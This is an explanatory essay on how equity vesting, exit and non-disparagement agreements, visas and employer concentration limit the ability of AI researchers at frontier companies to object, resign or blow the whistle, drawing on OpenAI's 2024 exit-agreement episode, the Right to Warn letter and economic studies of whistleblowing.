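# Whether AI researchers worried about risk can act on their ethics while their careers depend on AI companies

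## What ties an AI researcher to an employer

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best known, and they employ many of the people who worry most about what such models could do. Some of these employees make the models more capable. Others work on safety by testing models for dangerous abilities or studying alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Both groups get their pay, and often most of their wealth, from companies whose products they think could cause a catastrophe. How much this limits what they can do about the risk is partly an ethical question, but much depends on pay schedules, contracts and employment law.

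In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the most capable people. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at the company, wrote the same week, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men were responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, and both were staying. Hubinger's estimate is not far from those of the wider field. Nolan (2026), in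 *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

According to Nolan, Marks said that companies worried about AI's risks keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That explains the companies' behavior better than any one employee's. A researcher can think the work is dangerous and stay without contradicting herself, if she believes that her presence makes it a little safer and that someone more careless would replace her. But a researcher who depended too much on her job to leave or annoy her employer would behave in much the same way. An outsider can't easily tell which reason keeps a researcher there, and the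 researcher herself may not be sure.

Some people also suspect that the alarm is not sincere. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' share listings. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it wrote to sell its shares, fits that theory badly, because one would expect to find the most talk of extinction there if such talk helped sell shares. Anthropic did tell investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files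 Its S-1*, calls the treatment of alignment mostly "prosaic").

### Four ways to act on an objection

A researcher who thinks a piece of work is harmful can refuse to do it while trying to keep her job, which is called conscientious objection. She can object to a manager or the board. She can report the danger to an outsider who can act on it, such as a regulator or a journalist, which is the best-known form of whistleblowing. Or she can resign.

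In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two basic responses to an organisation one disagrees with. Exit is leaving it, and voice is trying to change it from within. Resigning is exit. Objecting internally is voice, and so is reporting a concern outside the organisation while keeping one's job, though the audience is larger. Refusing a task falls somewhere between the two, since the objector withdraws from that task but stays for the rest.

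Hirschman examined how exit and voice affect each other. Managers listen more to a critic who might leave. But when leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and they are also the most likely to complain. Loyalty delays their exit and gives their complaints time to have an effect. On this account, a tie that makes leaving harder keeps a critic in the organisation but makes her threat to leave less believable.

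Unlike a customer, who can usually complain and keep shopping at the same store, an employee who complains may lose her job. If she speaks up, she risks losing everything she would give up by resigning.

### Salary, equity and vesting

Salary is the simplest tie, but it is probably a weak one for a researcher in demand, because a rival company will match it. It matters more to someone who wants to leave for a university or a charity. Equity, the shares or rights to shares that employees receive as part of their pay, is much harder to replace.

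Companies grant equity mainly in two forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price set at the time of the grant, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met certain conditions. The employee earns either kind of grant gradually, a process called vesting, and loses whatever has not vested when they leave. Many vesting schedules start with a cliff, a minimum time in the job before anything vests.

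In a hypothetical example, a researcher receives stock units worth $4m, vesting in equal monthly parts over 48 months with a six-month cliff. Each monthly part is worth about $83,000 at the grant value, and the first six vest together at month 6.

| Leaves at | Keeps, at grant value | Forgoes, at grant value | Keeps, if the share price doubles | Forgoes, if the share price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
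| Month 4 | nothing | $4m | nothing | $8m |
| Month 6 | $0.5m | $3.5m | $1m | $7m |
| Month 18 | $1.5m | $2.5m | $3m | $5m |
| Month 48 | $4m | nothing | $8m | nothing |

At month 18, with the share price doubled, she has $3m that nobody can take back and $5m that she will receive only if she stays. The $3m makes leaving easier, since it may be enough to live on for years while she does unpaid or badly paid work, but the $5m gives her a reason to stay. A rising share price increases both sums, and which one influences her more depends on the person. A first few million probably buys most of the independence that money can buy, in which case the price rise makes her freer on balance, even though she would give up more money by leaving now. In the simple example, her financial reason to stay also weakens every month as more shares vest. In practice, companies often make further grants, each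 with its own schedule, so the unvested balance may never run down to zero.

The hiring grant of Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, shows how a real vesting schedule works. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that in 2024 he received 14 million options at an exercise price of $1.30, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three, or about 292,000 options a month. At Anthropic's public offering price of $83 a share in November 2026, each further month in the job was worth nearly $24m after subtracting the exercise price, compared with a salary of $850,000 a year. Rao is an executive who joined before the company's value soared, and few researchers will have anything comparable. But the ratio between his salary and his equity helps explain why salary is the smaller consideration.

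Equity terms vary, and competition for staff has loosened some of them. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was dropping its requirement that new employees work for six months before any of their equity vests.

### What the share listings changed

Vested shares don't give a researcher financial freedom until she can sell them. A private company's shares don't trade on an open market, so employees mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets selected holders sell. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, for about $4.66bn of shares at $25.91 each, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

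Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company had valued them at $17.66 each at the end of 2025. A $4m grant made at that price would have been worth about $22m at the first day's close, and about $17m of it would still have been unvested on the invented schedule above.

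Anthropic employees could not sell all their vested shares at once when the company listed. A listing usually comes with a lock-up, a period in which existing holders may not sell. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders and other large holders (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). Ordinary staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. It is unclear how many sold on the first day, when protesters outside called for a freeze on AI (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The lock-up delays the money but does not require anyone to stay in the job, because a researcher who resigns keeps her vested shares. However, it gives her a personal interest in the share price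 during the months when she might want to criticise the company.

Anthropic's staff seem to have more wealth that depends on their staying than wealth they could take with them. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that option holders had paper gains of $119bn at 30 September 2026, about $73bn of it on vested options, which leaves $46bn unvested. Employees also had 1.03 billion stock units for which they had not yet served the required time, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*; these were worth about $85bn at the offer price. Staff could therefore have left with roughly $73bn of a total of just over $200bn. This comparison mixes two share prices, and it leaves out shares that staff already owned outright and the proceeds of earlier sales, so it somewhat understates how free they are to leave.

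The split also differs greatly from person to person. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so at least four in five had been there for less than two years. NDTV Profit calculates an average of nearly $44m per employee, but this is a poor guide to what any one of them holds. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1m in equity, a figure that Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán* relays from CNN. Sacra, a research firm, counted only vested equity but included former staff, and arrived at roughly 2,800 people. Both numbers come from models that Reuters could not verify. Still, the gap is what one would expect if a large part of the workforce must stay to receive much of its equity.

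Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that people at Anthropic understand what they would give up by leaving, so few do. He has no special insight into their motives, and people also stay in jobs they like. More usefully, he observed that an employee's fortune depends far more on joining early than on holding a senior post. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, some of the most worried people may be senior recruits of the past year, who still have the most to lose.

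OpenAI has not yet gone public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the listing had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and by 1 December the company expected it in the first half of that year. Weak investor interest had also led OpenAI to lower the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4tn to $1.25tn, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Because OpenAI is still private, its employees rely on share sales that the company arranges, such as the one in October 2025 in which current and former staff sold about $6.6bn of shares. The company has a large say over who takes part in these sales, and this power became important in the 2024 dispute over its exit agreements.

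### Dismissal, secrecy and the right to stay in the country

Most American employees work at will, which means either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Because of vesting, the invented researcher would lose the same $2.5m if she were dismissed at month 18 as if she resigned, unless her contract provides otherwise. She has to consider that loss before she refuses a task or presses an objection. Various statutes forbid retaliation, meaning dismissing or otherwise harming an employee for speaking up or refusing, but they cover only certain kinds of conduct, and an employer can hide its real reason behind a pretext. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, requires a fair reason for dismissal once an employee has served a qualifying period.

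Confidentiality mainly restricts what employees can report outside the company. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to share confidential information, which at a frontier company includes most of the evidence an outsider would want, such as test results, training plans and incident records. Hubinger and Marks could publish their opinions without disclosing any of it. Companies tolerate a good deal of this, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes their policies on what researchers may post as largely freewheeling. A researcher who wanted to prove that a particular model had failed a particular test would face a different risk, because they might have to disclose confidential results. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, will have reminded others of that risk. Some contracts have also included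 non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism even when it is based on public facts.

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. California does not enforce these clauses against ordinary employees, so a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco can move to a competitor the next week. English courts will enforce them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to clauses lasting up to a year, while still paying them. Such a clause is a real obstacle for a researcher who wants to take her skills to a company she trusts more, though someone leaving the industry altogether loses little.

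A foreign researcher's right to live in the country may also depend on the job. The H-1B, the main American visa for specialist workers, requires an employer to petition for it. When the job ends, the holder normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave, and any application for permanent residence that her employer was supporting may have to start again. If she loses her job after an argument with her manager, she may have to take her children out of school and move abroad, in addition to losing the income and unvested shares that a citizen would lose. Her safest exit is to another large company that can file the papers quickly, which may well be another frontier AI company. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying Politico, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists visa decisions affecting its employees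 among the ways officials might respond to the company's public positions on AI safety.

### Few employers, shared beliefs, little authority

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than almost any organisation can buy. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models therefore has only a handful of possible employers. All of them are in the race that worries her, so moving from one to another doesn't resolve her concern. Leaving them all means giving up early access to the systems she thinks most need study, which is a serious non-financial reason for a safety researcher to stay.

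Friendship and identity also tie researchers to their employers, though these ties don't depend on a contract and are harder to put a price on. Many safety researchers joined believing they were making a dangerous technology less dangerous, and they work with friends who believe the same. A researcher who resigns in protest is telling those friends that they are doing harm, and perhaps admitting to having done harm for several years. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as convinced that nobody else would act responsibly, and anyone who believes that can easily see resignation as desertion. This is a strong form of what Hirschman called loyalty.

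Staying is easier to defend as the responsible choice if those who stay can stop something. Safety teams mostly advise. They run tests and write assessments, and executives decide whether to train or release the model. At Anthropic, others also hold most of the formal voting power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board. Other employees receive a special class of share that votes "only on certain limited matters". Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would give employees some power over the trustees, but not a veto over training or releasing a model.

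The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered a few of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi argues that this gives them enormous informal leverage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25m donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they also helped push the company towards supporting regulation in several states, but OpenAI says its policy positions come from what it sees in its own technology. Even if the employees are right, the successes that Curi lists concern political donations, legislation and dealings with the Pentagon, and none involved researchers stopping a model. She also says the leverage belongs to a "small cadre", so a second-year safety researcher on a visa may not have any.

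### Researchers outside the companies

University researchers and nonprofit evaluators (groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities) don't work for frontier companies, but they still depend on them for models to study. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. Outsiders can examine a frontier model only if a company sells it to the public or agrees to give them access.

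AI companies decide how much access outside evaluators get to their models. In early September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, CBS News reported. These include Britain's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that many regard as the world's leading tester of such models. OpenAI had let the same institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. If a company can withhold a model from a government institute, a small nonprofit has very little to bargain with, and its staff will know that they might not be invited back after a harsh report. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which should give them a much better view, though they would still be there on terms the company had accepted.

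Researchers also depend on AI companies for money, though some groups limit this. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, says it has taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Other researchers take grants. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a $10m fund for outside work on the safety of superhuman AI, with awards of $100,000 to $2m for university laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Although the fund was a small expense for OpenAI, a $2m award can pay several researchers at a university laboratory for years.

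The prospect of future jobs also ties researchers to AI companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. If a doctoral student publicly attacks a frontier company, it may be one of the few places where she could later do the same research with enough computing power. Her professor, who has tenure and a public grant, has much less to fear, and neither has unvested shares to lose.

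## OpenAI's exit agreements and Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Few outsiders knew this, because anyone who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign. On 11 May he said publicly what he might lose by refusing, and within two weeks the press had published the documents and OpenAI had dropped the terms.

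### What departing staff had to sign

The main document was a general release, in which a departing employee normally gives up any legal claims against the employer. OpenAI's version also contained non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Kelsey Piper of Vox saw the text and reported, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), that it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days, or who signed and later broke the agreement, stood to lose all their vested equity.

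In practice, people often had much less than 60 days, and most people signed. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents for a second report, and in two of the cases it reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to read them, OpenAI replied that it required a signature within the seven days. When another employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI said that not signing could affect their equity.

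One former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said he could not take part in future tender offers, the main way to turn OpenAI shares into cash. He would have kept his shares but might not have been able to sell them for many years, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

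The incorporation papers of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell, and let it cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Even former employees on good terms with OpenAI had reason to worry about this discretion. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2m of shares while current employees could sell $10m, according to a CNBC report that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #8*.

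### Why a threat to vested equity is different

The hypothetical researcher of the previous section, who leaves at month 18 of a $4m grant, normally keeps $1.5m and forgoes $2.5m, which was pay for 30 months of work she will now not do. She loses the $2.5m whether she leaves to denounce the company or to look after her children, so once she has gone it gives her no reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's terms also put the $1.5m at risk, and she could protect it by staying silent. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI had attached a financial penalty to voice after exit, on top of the unvested equity that employees normally lose by exiting.

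The threat also grew the longer a researcher stayed. By month 48 the researcher has no unvested equity from this grant to keep her from leaving, but the company can threaten the whole $4m. The company therefore had the most power over long-serving staff, who were likely to know the most. Vested equity should make a researcher more independent, but the threat made it another reason to do what the company wanted.

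Companies sometimes pay departing employees for a promise not to criticise them, and OpenAI seems to have made one such offer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom it dismissed in 2024, says he was close to the date when his first equity would vest and that OpenAI offered him nearly $1m in equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused. Signing would have given him equity he did not yet own, whereas staff with vested equity got nothing for signing beyond what they had already earned.

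This also made the agreement look legally weak, because a contract normally requires each side to give something. OpenAI could have replied that its staff had accepted from the start that they would have to sign a release, though few of them could have guessed that it would include a lifelong ban on criticism. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI dropped the terms before any court had ruled on them.

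### What Kokotajlo refused, and what he risked

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. By the time he left, he thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any mental work a human can) by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He gave these figures to The New York Times, in a report republished by the NZ Herald. He also said he urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed.

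When Kokotajlo resigned, he told OpenAI he could not sign the exit agreement because he did not think the policy was ethical. He and his wife had decided his freedom to speak was worth more to them than the equity.

Estimates of how much Kokotajlo risked vary. TIME puts it at approximately $2m. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports insiders who report problems at AI companies, puts it at nearly $2m in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo told The New York Times it was roughly $1.7m, which is probably the best figure, although he had written in May that it was unclear how to value the equity. He had also estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both numbers are about right, he was prepared to leave his family with about $300,000.

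Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but by refusing the exit agreement he kept the right to criticise OpenAI in general terms, and he soon used it. He told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and that some OpenAI staff thought this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. A former employee who had signed the exit agreement could hardly have made the allegation without risking their shares.

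### How OpenAI came to withdraw the terms

The equity first came up in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A user called simeon_c suggested that donors might reward Kokotajlo for not signing and asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo's reply, with the 85% estimate, spread widely on X. Piper published her first report on 17 May, and according to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Some participants in the forum exchange think it prompted her reporting, but this is not certain.

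Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Four days later Vox published incorporation papers that contained such clauses and that Altman had signed in April 2023. He may not have read them closely, but some senior people knew of the provision before the press did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. OpenAI then promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the old terms, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage the employee.

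OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's vested equity may well be true. Kokotajlo resigned in April, so his 60 days had probably not run out when Altman apologised, and he kept his shares. But the threat could silence people without OpenAI ever carrying it out. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list meant to establish which former staff could speak freely, at one point included only seven people who had said publicly that the terms did not bind them. One of them was Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic.

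OpenAI told some former staff that it was releasing them from the agreement, but told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" it, which is a weaker promise. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received a release but noticed that he still could not acknowledge that the agreement had existed. He had to write to the company for permission. Piper later said she was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely, partly because around half a dozen former employees she already knew had told her of their release.

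Kokotajlo kept his equity because the story embarrassed OpenAI, and he never had to establish a legal right to it. The outcome might have been different if the case had been less striking or the company had cared less about its reputation. As Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had let it propose such terms. Another company could still try them. Former staff complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in July 2024, but neither side has made any result public.

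Refusing would also cost more now. Vox put OpenAI's value at about $80bn in May 2024, and by December 2026 the company was seeking a valuation of $1.25tn. New shares will have diluted Kokotajlo's stake since then, but a researcher with a similar stake would probably be risking many times $1.7m.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the companies building the most advanced AI. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it mainly protected reports of illegal acts. Many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

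1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
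4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

The letter has 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The New York Times counted only nine current and former OpenAI employees in the group, and Gantt, writing for a Harvard labour law blog, also attributes the letter to nine. Seven signatories gave their names and six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said those four feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at a frontier company, and he said he had no particular complaint about his employer.

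The fourth principle caused the most argument. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and that some of those secrets could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He also thought it would backfire. He wrote that AI companies had for years let their staff discuss catastrophe in public on the understanding that they would not leak, and that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected leaks. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example answers only part of Achiam's worry, since she was describing objections raised inside a company and he was also worried about disclosures to outsiders such as newspapers.

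Achiam's case for secrecy is serious. A rival or a hostile government could use stolen model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or details of training methods, so a safety researcher who fears misuse of AI also has reason to keep them secret. Bullock and Arnold support stronger whistleblower protection but accept that an overly broad law would let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor.

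Still, none of this justifies OpenAI's exit agreement. A non-disclosure agreement already protected the company's secrets. The non-disparagement terms also banned criticism even when it revealed nothing confidential, which protected OpenAI's reputation but did little for anyone's security.

The signatories also wanted to keep leaking from becoming routine. Mowshowitz reports that two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, said the fourth principle was meant to make companies build a proper reporting process, since a company without one would face public disclosure. Mowshowitz shared the aim but thought the principle went too far, partly because he doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate. He did think it reasonable to ask companies not to sue people who raise concerns about risk. That would help, because an employee who can accept losing her job may still fear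 a ruinous claim for damages.

### What the companies promise now

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and confirms that they may report to government agencies. The company has also run an anonymous hotline since spring 2024. AIWI reviewed the policy and found that the protections might not be legally binding, and that it was unclear how independent investigations would be from the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives.

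Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in its own standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. He added that people who had signed them were free to say so. In early 2026 AIWI still described OpenAI as the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, while Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it.

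The table compares the two companies' known commitments with what the signatories asked for.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism, no threat to vested equity | Mostly met, though mutual non-disparagement agreements remain | Mostly met since mid-2024 |
| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met: anonymous hotline and a stated right to report to agencies | Partly met: anonymous hotline for breaches of its own safety policy |
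| 3. Freedom to raise concerns in public | Some tolerance in practice | Some tolerance in practice, as Hubinger's and Marks's posts suggest |
| 4. No retaliation for a confidential disclosure as a last resort | No known commitment | Closest: says confidentiality terms cannot block safety whistleblowing, but has no known commitment on disclosure to the public |

The Anthropic entry in the last row is based on the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades the main developers. One measure is whether a company has said that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. AIWI reports that in the edition current in January 2026, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 on this measure, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had disclosed no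 such protection. Google therefore seems to offer partial protection on confidentiality, but there is too little public information to say that Google DeepMind fully meets any of the four principles. Meta has no known commitment to any of them.

Meta has also continued to enforce a non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who published a critical book about the company. Meta obtained an order that stops her from disparaging it. A British member of parliament said she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. Her case did not concern AI risk, but it suggests what OpenAI's former staff might have faced if OpenAI had tried to enforce their agreements.

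The index is better evidence of what companies say than of what they do. The institute found no publicly reported retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic between the summer and late 2025, which could mean that the companies treated complaints fairly or that nobody dared to make one. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is a harder test of its policy. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, endorse California's law in September 2025. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

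Vested equity can worry people after they leave a company, even when no one threatens to take it away. A former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company told Fortune in July 2026 that he was "stressing" about his locked-up shares, which were a huge part of his net worth. He did not say that this affected what he was willing to say about OpenAI.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, doubts that money was the main reason people stayed quiet. She had signed the exit agreement, and she wrote in 2024 that the risk of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. In her experience, confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism. A company might be less keen to collaborate with a critic, or might make life harder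 for the critic's colleagues. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

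## Studies of how pay and job security affect speaking up

Beth Barnes was describing her own case, which may not be typical because she had already sold her shares. Economists and accounting researchers have studied whether money affects speaking up in much larger groups, mostly at companies that committed fraud or broke safety rules. Nobody appears to have done the same at AI companies, so the best measurements come from other industries, and what we know about AI researchers comes from interviews and a few surveys.

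### Stock options and silence about fraud

A stock option can lose its value much faster than a share. Suppose an employee's options let her buy shares at $20 and the shares now trade at $30, so each option would earn her $10. If news of an accounting fraud cuts the price by 40%, to $18, a shareholder still has 60% of the value of her shares, but the employee would gain nothing by exercising her options. She therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet about the fraud, and managers who are hiding a fraud have a reason to give their staff more options.

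Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 663 American firms whose shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. During the alleged misreporting, these firms granted more stock options to ordinary staff than control firms did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Fortune (2017) reported a 14% increase during the alleged misreporting. Rank-and-file grants averaged 2.49% of all shares at the sued firms and 1.62% at the control firms. Among the sued firms, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblowing allegation.

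This suggests, but doesn't show, that the options kept employees quiet. A fast-growing company that is short of cash may be more likely both to pay its staff in options and to exaggerate its profits. Most ordinary employees never see the accounts, so many of those who said nothing probably knew of nothing to report. In a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

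Employees with options might also help produce the misleading figures. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, companies did more earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better. This is also a correlation, but if options do lead to more earnings management, some of the employees who stayed silent had taken part and had their own conduct to hide.

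The effect of equity on speaking up can depend on when it can be sold. A shareholder who can't sell for years might want someone to stop a fraud early, before it ruins the company. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, makes this argument. Someone who could sell tomorrow has more to gain from a few more months of silence, and the paper cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that unrestricted stock made managers less likely to report wrongdoing.

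Early Anthropic employees' options behave much like ordinary shares. An option with an exercise price of $1.30, like Krishna Rao's, loses about 41% of its value if an $83 share falls by 40%. Newer staff mostly hold stock units, which also fall in line with the share price. The leverage of options therefore probably matters less at Anthropic than it did at the firms in the fraud study, although a 41% loss on options worth several million dollars is still large.

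### What speaking up costs

The effect of pay is hard to separate from everything else about a company because the company chooses what it pays. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) avoided this problem by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which American states set and employers don't control. These increases reduce the cost to workers of being fired, the most obvious form of retaliation. They counted the safety complaints that employees at individual workplaces filed with the regulator.

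Complaints increased after benefits went up. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the new complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where workers had more reason to expect retaliation. We would expect a more even increase if better benefits had made all workers more willing to complain. However, states don't raise benefits at random, and a legislature that raises them may also be changing other things that affect workers.

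This is probably the best evidence that job security makes people speak up, but the sums are tiny compared with pay at AI companies. California pays at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. The hypothetical researcher who leaves at month 18 forgoes $2.5m of unvested equity, more than 200 times as much. Her nearest equivalent to unemployment insurance is vested equity that she can sell. The finding therefore gives some support to the idea that a researcher's first few million dollars make her freer to object.

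In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposed the fraud in all reported cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In a 2007 version of the paper, they credited employees with revealing 19% of the frauds, more than industry regulators (16%), the media (14%), auditors (14%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (6%). Employees did this although it was not their job and most of them had a great deal to lose.

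Of the employees the published article could identify by name, 82% said that their company had fired them, forced them to resign or significantly changed their duties. According to the article, it is more surprising that some employees talked at all than that most kept quiet. But the 82% figure is based on a small number of people, probably a few dozen at most, and on their own allegations. It also leaves out anyone who raised a concern early enough for the company to correct the problem before it became a fraud case.

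A larger study, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, followed up to 1,168 people who had sued their employers under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government. It used court papers, a professional networking site and background checks to trace their careers, finances and social lives, and it also found substantial harm, especially to rank-and-file employees. The average employee who raises a concern may fare better, since these disputes all went as far as a lawsuit, but an employee deciding whether to speak doesn't know in advance whether hers will too.

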